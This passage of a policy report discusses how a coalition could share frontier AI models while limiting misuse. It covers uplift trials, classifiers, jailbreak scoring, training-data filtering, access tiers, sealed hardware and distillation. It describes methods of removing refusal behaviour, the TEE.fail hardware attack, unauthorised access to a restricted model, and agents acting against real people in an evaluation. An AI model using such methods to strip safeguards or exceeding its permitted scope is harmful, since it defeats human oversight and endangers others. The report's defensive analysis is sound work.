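Testing dangerous abilities also carries risks. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. It paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its work only after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test design, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A Collaborative would need comparable controls, or an agreement with a national institute that has them.

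### Laboratory trials with novices

For biology, researchers can measure uplift directly by giving some people a model and others only the internet. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters. Participants were trained in safety and in using AI models, but not in the laboratory work. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

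The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The uplift was 0.79, where 1 means no effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with the models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

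Other results suggested a modest benefit. About 69 per cent of the model group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a 1.4-fold uplift for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

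So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to settle whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, so the trial leaves out much of what a real project involves.

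*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found much greater uplift on problems that people could solve at a computer. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts using the internet had attempted four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three.

The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 suggests that models help novices much more with reasoning than with practical work. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any model, perhaps because they could watch someone demonstrate a technique. They also struggled to use the models well. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers that the novices didn't catch, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices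 using them. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use models or companies make them easier to use, even if the models stay the same.

But Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and models have changed since then. They also warned against treating their result as a worst case, so it would be weak evidence for releasing a model in late 2026.

### Why skilled teams need separate tests

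Even a large trial with novices would be weak evidence of how much a model could help a coalition whose members include military laboratories and intelligence agencies. The novices struggled with manual skills that a trained biologist has already mastered. A trained biologist can also ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, which Hong and colleagues give as one reason AI has helped professional researchers more than the people in their trial.

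Skilled teams also start with more expertise. A state hacking unit gains nothing from a model that explains techniques the unit already teaches to recruits, but it would gain from one that solves problems its own experts couldn't or lets it run far more operations at once. A capable team could probably break into a network like Zero Energy unaided, but it would need scarce specialists for each attempt.

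Uplift is usually measured as a ratio of success rates, which can understate how much a model helps a skilled team. Suppose a model raises novices' chance of success from 1 per cent to 3 per cent and a state team's from 60 per cent to 80 per cent. The novices' uplift is threefold and the state team's only 1.33-fold, but the model adds 2 successes per hundred attempts by novices and 20 per hundred by state teams. The expected harm also depends on how many attempts each group makes and how much damage each success does. There are far more novices, and a state team may choose more important targets, but the threat of retaliation may deter it.

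A Collaborative would therefore need to test the model with each group it plans to serve. For skilled users, it could recruit experienced professionals to attempt a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and randomly assign some of them to use the model. Governments would be unlikely to lend their best hacking teams, so the Collaborative would have to allow for teams better than the ones it tested. The AISI tests with safeguards disabled are a useful supplement because they show what a model can do without human help, but a skilled team that controlled the weights could add its own tools and training.

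### Safeguards and the severity of jailbreaks

If a model gives some group too much uplift, the operator can try to block the harmful uses and allow the rest. For Claude Fable 5, a model from mid-2026, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

The classifiers sort cyber requests by the balance of harm and benefit. Anthropic aims to block clearly harmful work, such as ransomware or sabotage of power and water systems, and to allow routine defence, such as repairing known flaws. Many requests fall in between. For example, a security firm that attacks a client's network with permission, to test its defences, makes requests that look just like a criminal's. Anthropic blocks most of this in-between work until it can better limit access to trusted users. It judges the search for new flaws by uplift, and tries to block Fable 5 from finding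 flaws that other widely available models would miss.

Anthropic also blocks many harmless requests to leave a safety margin. A wider margin stops more attacks but frustrates more legitimate users.

Fable 5's classifiers block some work that a Collaborative might want to do to protect its members' infrastructure, such as testing the control systems of power plants. A Collaborative could verify that a request came from a member's cybersecurity agency, but it would have much more trouble verifying that the agency repaired the flaws it found and didn't pass them to a hacking unit.

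Even a strict classifier will miss some requests. After the US order of June 2026, which a jailbreak prompted, Anthropic introduced new classifiers that it said blocked the behaviour in the vast majority of cases, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Some jailbreaks expose minor misbehaviour and others make a model far more dangerous, so Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating them, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The scale uses four scores:

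- Capability gain is the uplift the jailbreak gives over an attacker's existing tools. The highest score is for expert-level work, or for greatly speeding up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is the number of targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A jailbreak that exposes only a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
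- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, can score zero.

Anthropic adds these scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at level 0. Reviewers may not lower the result, but they may raise it, for example if no quick repair is possible or if the jailbreak has already exposed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

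A shared scale would let a Collaborative and its members agree in advance how to respond to each level, rather than argue about it during an emergency. But Anthropic's version suits a company worried about outsiders. If a member's intelligence agency discovered a powerful jailbreak and kept it secret, other members would have no report to score. If they later found the same technique, they might rate it hard to discover even though a capable attacker was already using it. A Collaborative should assume that skilled members can find jailbreaks on their own. Scoring also requires judgement, and an operator has an interest in rating its own failures as minor, so someone independent should check the scores.

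### Removing dangerous material before training

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. This changes the model itself, so some protection remains even if someone copies the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the method for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained fairly small language models from scratch, using automated filters to remove text related to biological threats from some of the training data. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after training.

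Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone included in a request or let them find with a search tool. This is a serious limitation for a coalition because it means filtering offers the least protection against the most skilled users. A novice may not know which documents to supply, but a state laboratory would already have them.

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the model's training tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both before training the version it planned to release, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

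To measure the effect, Moonshot compared that version with a similar one trained without the filtering. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. Each model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the filtered one 81 per cent, and their predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3 per cent. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57.2-point increase, or about a sixth.

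The reduction looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Both versions solved most of the tasks, so a harder test might show the difference between them more clearly. But a model that fails on about one flaw in five is still very useful to an attacker, who can usually move on to another.

AISI's tests confirm that the filtered model is effective at cyberattacks. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed similarly on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only in June, and no open-weight model had reached that level before.

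Two things may explain why filtering did less for Moonshot than for O'Brien and colleagues. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Hacking may also be harder to separate from useful work than virology is. A model that can read a large program, understand how it fails and test a repair has most of the skills it needs to exploit the failure, and filtering out material about hacking doesn't remove those skills.

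*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot aimed not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weaker goal than making K3.1 Pro harmless. Moonshot argued that stronger closed models had been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations secure old software that rarely gets attention. But a release can give attackers real uplift without advancing the frontier, because someone running K3.1 Pro privately doesn't have to get past classifiers or risk losing an account, as users of those closed models do.

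Before sharing a weakened version of its model, the Collaborative should test it from scratch, as it would a new model. Testers should try to restore the missing abilities through further training, documents and search tools. The Collaborative should then compare the weakened version with models its users can already download. For example, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's own test, higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro, so withholding K3.1 Pro from someone who had V4.1-Flash would do little to limit what they could do on tasks of that kind.

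A weakened version is most promising for services like health advice or tutoring in basic subjects. These services have little need for a model that can write software, so a developer could remove far more of the model's capabilities than Moonshot did. For a model meant to repair power grid software, removing enough capabilities to make it safe would probably also make it useless for the job.

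## Choosing how members get access

Developers have no reliable way to make a model safe for general release while keeping it good enough to repair power grid software. Most of the protection for such a model has to come from controlling what members can access and on what terms.

AI laboratories once generally either published a model or kept it to themselves. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes an option between these, in which the developer keeps the model and lets outsiders use it, with limits on what they can do with it and learn about it. By 2026 companies had built several versions of this arrangement, and a Collaborative could copy or combine them.

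### Six forms of access

| Form of access | What a member can do | Routes of diffusion it opens | Can the operator withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Run, study and retrain the model, as can anyone else | Misuse without monitoring; unlimited copying through outputs; some know-how. Nobody needs to steal the weights | No |
| Weights licensed to each member | The same, within the terms of a contract | Misuse out of the operator's sight; unlimited copying through outputs; theft or leaks at every member's site; some know-how | Only on paper, since nobody can confirm that every copy is gone |
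| Weights sealed in hardware at member sites | Use the model on its own soil, and retrain it only as the approved software allows | Misuse and copying through outputs, within limits set by the sealed software; theft by someone who defeats the hardware | Yes, if the system needs regular permission to run and the hardware holds |
| Hosted access for all members | Send requests and build services on the model | Misuse by any user; copying through outputs; theft at the operator's sites | Yes, at once |
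| Hosted access for vetted users only | The same for approved staff, often with fewer safeguards | Misuse by fewer people, each of whom could do more harm; copying through outputs; theft at the operator's sites | Yes, at once |
| Results without model access | Receive finished work, such as a repaired program | Misuse of the results, or of the model by the operator's staff; theft at the operator's sites | Future work, yes; delivered results, no |

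Training know-how spreads mostly through staff, so its spread depends less on how members get access. Weights reveal a model's architecture but little about the training data or the failed experiments behind it.

A Collaborative can combine these forms, for example by publishing a tutoring model while sending power companies only repairs.

### Why releasing weights is permanent

A developer that publishes weights can't recall the copies or correct mistakes in them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has to install a corrected version, and people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason not to.

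Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can run it without the operator's filters and monitoring, but the model will still refuse harmful requests if it was trained to. Developers usually add this refusal training late, after the model has acquired its knowledge and skills. Someone can undo it by briefly training the model on examples of harmful requests being answered. This takes very little compute compared with the original training, and the model keeps most of its abilities. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that this extra training is often unnecessary. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, they found a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals, and the models largely stopped refusing when the researchers suppressed it.

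Holders can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which harmless-looking changes during further training damaged a model's safety behaviour, and standard tests often missed the damage. A health ministry that trained a licensed model on its own language could weaken the model's safeguards without knowing.

Licensing the weights to governments, instead of publishing them, limits the number of holders and lets the operator know who they are. The operator could also make tiny changes to each copy so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source. But a licence is hard to enforce against a state. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A member that broke its licence would risk losing later models but would keep the one it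 already had.

An operator can therefore loosen access at any time but can't tighten it after releasing the weights, which is a reason to start with restricted access when testers are unsure about a model. Seger and colleagues similarly recommend that developers keep some highly capable models closed at first and perhaps release them later, once safety methods have improved and societies can better withstand misuse. Özcan and colleagues recommend that developers open a model only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

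### Running a sealed model at a member's site

A member that distrusts foreign data centres could run the model in its own building without being able to read the weights. Confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep a program and its data secret from whoever owns the machine, is the technology for this. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the file to use it. A chip with confidential computing decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators and operating system can't read. Nvidia first added the feature to its AI chips with the H100, and it works with similar protections in Intel and AMD processors.

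For a Collaborative, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The Collaborative encrypts the weights and sends them to the member, who can't use them without the key.
2. The member's machine loads software that the Collaborative has approved, including the filters that block dangerous requests. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.
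3. The Collaborative's server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it sends the decryption key to the protected area.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside that area and starts answering requests.
5. The software asks for fresh permission at intervals, perhaps once a week. If the Collaborative refuses, the software erases the key and stops.

This arrangement could keep a model's safeguards in place when the model runs outside its operator's premises. If a member removed a filter, the fingerprint would change and the server would withhold the key. The member could also keep its questions and documents in its own country.

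The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. They used it to recover secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including attestation keys, and showed that they could use these to undermine Nvidia's protection too. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one, and the Collaborative's server would then send it the key to the weights. Intel and AMD don't claim that their technology stops attacks of this kind.

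A company that rents machines from a reputable cloud provider can tolerate that exclusion, but it is a serious problem for a Collaborative because the member government owns the building and could give its own experts weeks alone with the hardware. In 2026, confidential computing could make it much harder for a curious administrator or a remote intruder to take the weights, but it could not guarantee that a determined state would fail, and one success would leak the sealed model permanently.

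Sealing the weights also leaves other risks. Someone can still misuse the model if a request gets past the filters, or collect its answers to train another model. If the logs never leave the country, the Collaborative may not notice either of these. A mistake in the approved software could expose the weights without any attack on the chip. The member would also still depend partly on the United States, because the Collaborative's server has to trust signatures from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which are based there.

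A Collaborative could reduce the danger by putting the machines in a jointly guarded building with tamper alarms. This arrangement would be close to hosted access from a site in the member's country, with the hardware as a second line of defence. Sealed hardware at an ordinary government site is already a reasonable choice for an older or weaker model, because its theft would matter less.

### The access tiers of 2026

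Companies with the strongest models chose hosted access in 2026, and increasingly varied the safeguards by user. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work but not make it generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

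The partners could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

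The same month, Anthropic began selling one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent distillation attempt, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still on.

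Under this approach, a Collaborative's members lose very little if their work is far from the dangerous fields. On a test of scientific work in November, Fable 5.2, the general version of the newer model, scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, scored 75.3, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The operator can also widen or narrow a user's permissions without training another model, and can trust someone with biology but not with hacking. But the versions differ only in the operator's software, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos too.

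In October, Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating an attack or analysing malicious software. Red Team Access allows authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and Specialized Access extends this to systems such as power grids and interbank payment systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets no default limit on users for Defense Access, but allows an organisation up to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. An organisation that exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until its number of users is back within the limit.

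OpenAI admitted many more people from the start. In April its Trusted Access for Cyber programme was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the programme's access levels worked in May. When asked to write a demonstration attack on a published flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help detect the flaw instead. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration but declined to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, built a tool for running the attack against a live server.

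In August OpenAI renamed the levels Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for specialists. It tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent of these requests, the same model under Blue to 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red to 95 per cent. These figures measure willingness to respond more than skill, and the specialist model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate test of finding flaws and reporting them well. In effect, approval for Red mostly gives specialists responses to requests that the standard model would usually refuse.

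OpenAI has since tightened what each tier allows as its models have improved. By late November, Blue users got fewer refusals from several older models, but they still faced the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless they also had Red. Astra is the model that broke into AISI's hardest test network in every attempt. One specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Red, according to OpenAI's guide to the programme. A Collaborative should likewise approve each user for a particular level of capability, so that someone vetted for this year's model doesn't automatically get next year's.

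### What defenders achieved with early access

Mythos Preview found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that testing tools had run five million times. Starting from an ordinary user's account, the model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

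Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox. Using an earlier Claude model, Mozilla had found about a tenth as many in an older version of Firefox. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's researchers found a serious flaw in Chrome, which Google fixed, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system.

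Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where small teams or volunteers often maintain the code. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that by the same date in May, Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 projects about 1,596 flaws, and they had repaired 97. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 repairs among the 2,736 flaws on Anthropic's public disclosure list. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings in total, so fewer than 1 per cent had led to a confirmed repair.

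These counts understate the benefit. Mozilla alone repaired more flaws than the whole disclosure list records, so the list evidently omits much of what partners fixed in their own software. Many of the 26,153 findings also still needed checking. Even so, the contrast with Mozilla suggests that early access helps most when the recipient owns the code and employs people to repair it. If a Collaborative sent small projects thousands of reports without paying for repairs, it would mainly create a dangerous list of unrepaired flaws.

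Some security experts doubt that Mythos Preview was special enough to justify the restrictions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) rejects the claim that the model was better than others at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding details. Mythos Preview did lead in AISI's tests, but GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was not far behind. Anthropic predicted in June that many would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Restricted access could give defenders a head start of that length at most.

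### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Restricting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations did not keep everyone else out. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the project, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). By the time the story appeared, they had been using the model regularly for two weeks, though reportedly not for cybersecurity.

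One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor (Fortune, 2026). The group combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's practices and guessed where the model was located. Hackers had stolen the information from Mercor, a company that helps AI developers with training. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

Nothing in the reports suggests that the people who used the model copied its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. That would have been impossible if the weights had leaked. But the incident shows that vetting partners isn't enough if suppliers can also get access. A Collaborative would have its own contractors, and so would each member's agencies. The Collaborative should include all of these contractors' accounts when it counts the users of a "restricted" model.

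The later programmes have stricter requirements for users. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires login methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), devices that the organisation controls, and background checks. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys. These measures make it less likely that someone will use a stolen or borrowed account, but they can't stop an approved employee from misusing the model.

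### Delivering results without model access

A Collaborative can do the work for members instead of giving them accounts. Anthropic's programme allows this and calls it a "managed service". A security firm's staff use the model on a customer's behalf and hand over only finished work they have reviewed, so the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lets approved security companies build its model into what they sell. Software can do part of this work too. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code with Mythos 5.2 and proposes repairs.

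For power grid software, a managed service would keep a member's engineers from using the model against another country's grid. It would be slower than direct access, since the Collaborative's staff would have to understand each system and check each result. The repairs could also help attackers, who can often work out a flaw by comparing a program before and after it is fixed, so the Collaborative would have to help members install repairs quickly.

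Nuclear fuel is an older example of a product supplied without the means to make it. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. The centrifuges that produce it can also enrich uranium to about 90 per cent, which is suitable for bombs. A country that fears losing its fuel supply therefore has a civilian reason to build a plant that could also serve a weapons programme.

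The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) fuel bank weakens that reason. Since 2019 the agency has kept a stock of low-enriched uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The 90 tonnes there would be enough to fill one large reactor. A member state can buy from the stock at the market price if exceptional events interrupt its supply and it can't find fuel elsewhere, provided it has accepted IAEA safeguards on its nuclear activities. Buyers don't have to give up the right to enrich uranium themselves.

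Hosted access and managed services follow the same principle as supplying reactor fuel, since members get the product while the means of making it stay elsewhere. But people can copy a model's answers indefinitely and even use them to train a rival model, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel and inspectors can measure what is left. A working attack program is also ready to use, unlike low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it can go into a bomb.

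The comparison with the IAEA's fuel bank also makes hosted access look more reliable than it is. A reactor can usually run for a year or more between refuellings, so a country that loses its supplier has time to apply to the bank, but access to a hosted model can end suddenly. The IAEA also owns its uranium, while a Collaborative that rents a company's model has no stock to release.

### Dependence and exposed data

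A hosted model can be switched off from abroad, as happened on 12 June 2026. Three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

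Defenders lost their tools along with everyone else. More than 100 security experts and executives told the government that removing the best defences "without a good reason" was dangerous, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A supplier has considerable power over those who rely on it even without government orders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools.

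Hosted access also lets the host see what members ask. Anthropic keeps all requests and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. A security agency's records could reveal the weaknesses in its own systems. The Associated Press reports that Mythos found flaws in classified American systems, and Senator Mark Warner said it had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The American agencies were working with an American company, but few other governments would let a foreign company store such results.

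Technical measures can answer much of the objection about data. Anthropic has promised to use the stored records only for safety, log every time an employee views them, and delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. It went further in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the system as combining automated monitoring with no data retention by Anthropic. The customer stores the requests and answers on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems check them there for misuse. The system was not yet generally available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. A Collaborative that adopted something similar would have to stop members from altering the records before they are checked, and agree on what an alert would reveal to its staff.

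Confidential computing can also protect a member's data at the operator's site. The member encrypts its request, and only the protected area can decrypt it. The operator would be the potential physical attacker, but it has a reputation to lose and would have to let outside inspectors examine its machines if members insisted. Members with the most sensitive systems could keep their code on their own premises and scan it with a sealed or open-weight model, though the results would be weaker.

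Dependence is harder to remove, because the operator's ability to end hosted access is what makes it safer than releasing weights. Keeping an open-weight model in reserve, like the uranium in the fuel bank, would make a sudden loss of access less damaging. Each member would have to test regularly that its hospitals and ministries can switch to the reserve model, and the model would need replacing every few months, unlike uranium.

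Such a reserve could be surprisingly good. A member that lost hosted access in December could still run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and so have about the same hacking capability that defenders lost in June. It would lack the newest models, which matters most for a team defending a power grid against an attacker who still has them.

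## Limiting the copying of a model through its outputs

Every answer from a hosted model leaves the operator's computers. A member that collects enough answers can train its own model on them, a method called distillation, and give it some of the hosted model's abilities.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that gives the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The process has four steps:

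1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if the operator shows it.
3. It filters the answers. A program can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student, usually an existing model, on the prompts and answers that remain.

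During training, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's actual next token. This is about 0.1 when *p* is 90 per cent and 4.6 when *p* is 1 per cent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the answers. The developer needs only the text of those answers, so it can train the student without access to the teacher's weights.

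A teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's own attempts. The student then learns partly by trial and error instead of only by imitation.

### What a student learns

Early attempts to copy models through their outputs seemed to achieve a lot with little effort. After Alpaca appeared in 2023, the developers of a similar model, Vicuna, claimed that it had reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident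 tone and frequent use of lists, which misled people who didn't check the facts.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate roughly 6,000 short factual questions with answers, and trained a model on those alone. The model's score on a test of similar questions rose from 20 to 27, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training the same model on general conversations instead lowered its score from 20 to 15.

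Reasoning models have since made distillation more powerful, because they write out their work before they answer and a student model can learn from each step. DeepSeek showed this with R1 in January 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the company generated long solutions with R1, kept the correct ones and trained six smaller models on them. The students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 learned from about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

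DeepSeek also trained one of the same starting models by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers without showing it R1's solutions. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports average scores of 71.55 for the distilled model and 58.45 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. When the French company Mistral made a similar comparison, the distilled model led by less, 60.71 to 58.91. Distillation can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a model distilled from R1 with its starting model, counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeded. The distilled model scored well above the starting model however many attempts both were given.

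DeepSeek and Mistral copied their own models and could see the full reasoning, while an outsider who sees only final answers has less to learn from. Even so, these results considerably weaken the 2023 conclusion. Gudibande and colleagues, who reached it, also argued that imitation fails when the student starts far behind the teacher, and that a better starting model helps more than extra answers. In 2026 anyone can download a starting model that is only months behind the frontier. A Collaborative should therefore expect a competent copier to gain real skills, particularly in mathematics and programming, where the copier can check answers automatically.

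### Whether safeguards carry over

A student may learn some of its teacher's caution. The imitators that Gudibande and colleagues trained produced less toxic text than their starting models because ChatGPT's answers included polite refusals. But *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models gave toxic responses to 20.3 per cent of benign prompts, compared with 17.7 per cent for ordinary instruction-trained models. Their rate of stereotyping was also more than twice as high, at 10.5 per cent compared with 4.9 per cent.

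Even a developer that tries to copy a teacher model's refusals can fail. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), student models trained on a teacher's refusals became easier to jailbreak and worse at mathematics. Removing borderline refusals from the training data restored much of the lost safety but not the lost mathematical ability.

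A copier who only wants the abilities has no reason to make that effort. It would normally discard refusals in the filtering step, because they don't show the student how to do anything. Copying the teacher's outputs also doesn't copy its classifiers. If the copier then publishes its model's weights, other people can remove any remaining caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also stresses this weakness of open-weight models.

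The operator's safeguards limit what a student model can learn directly, because it can't copy an explanation of how to make a nerve agent from a model that refuses to give one. But they don't remove the risk. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40 per cent of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

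### Evidence of copying on a large scale

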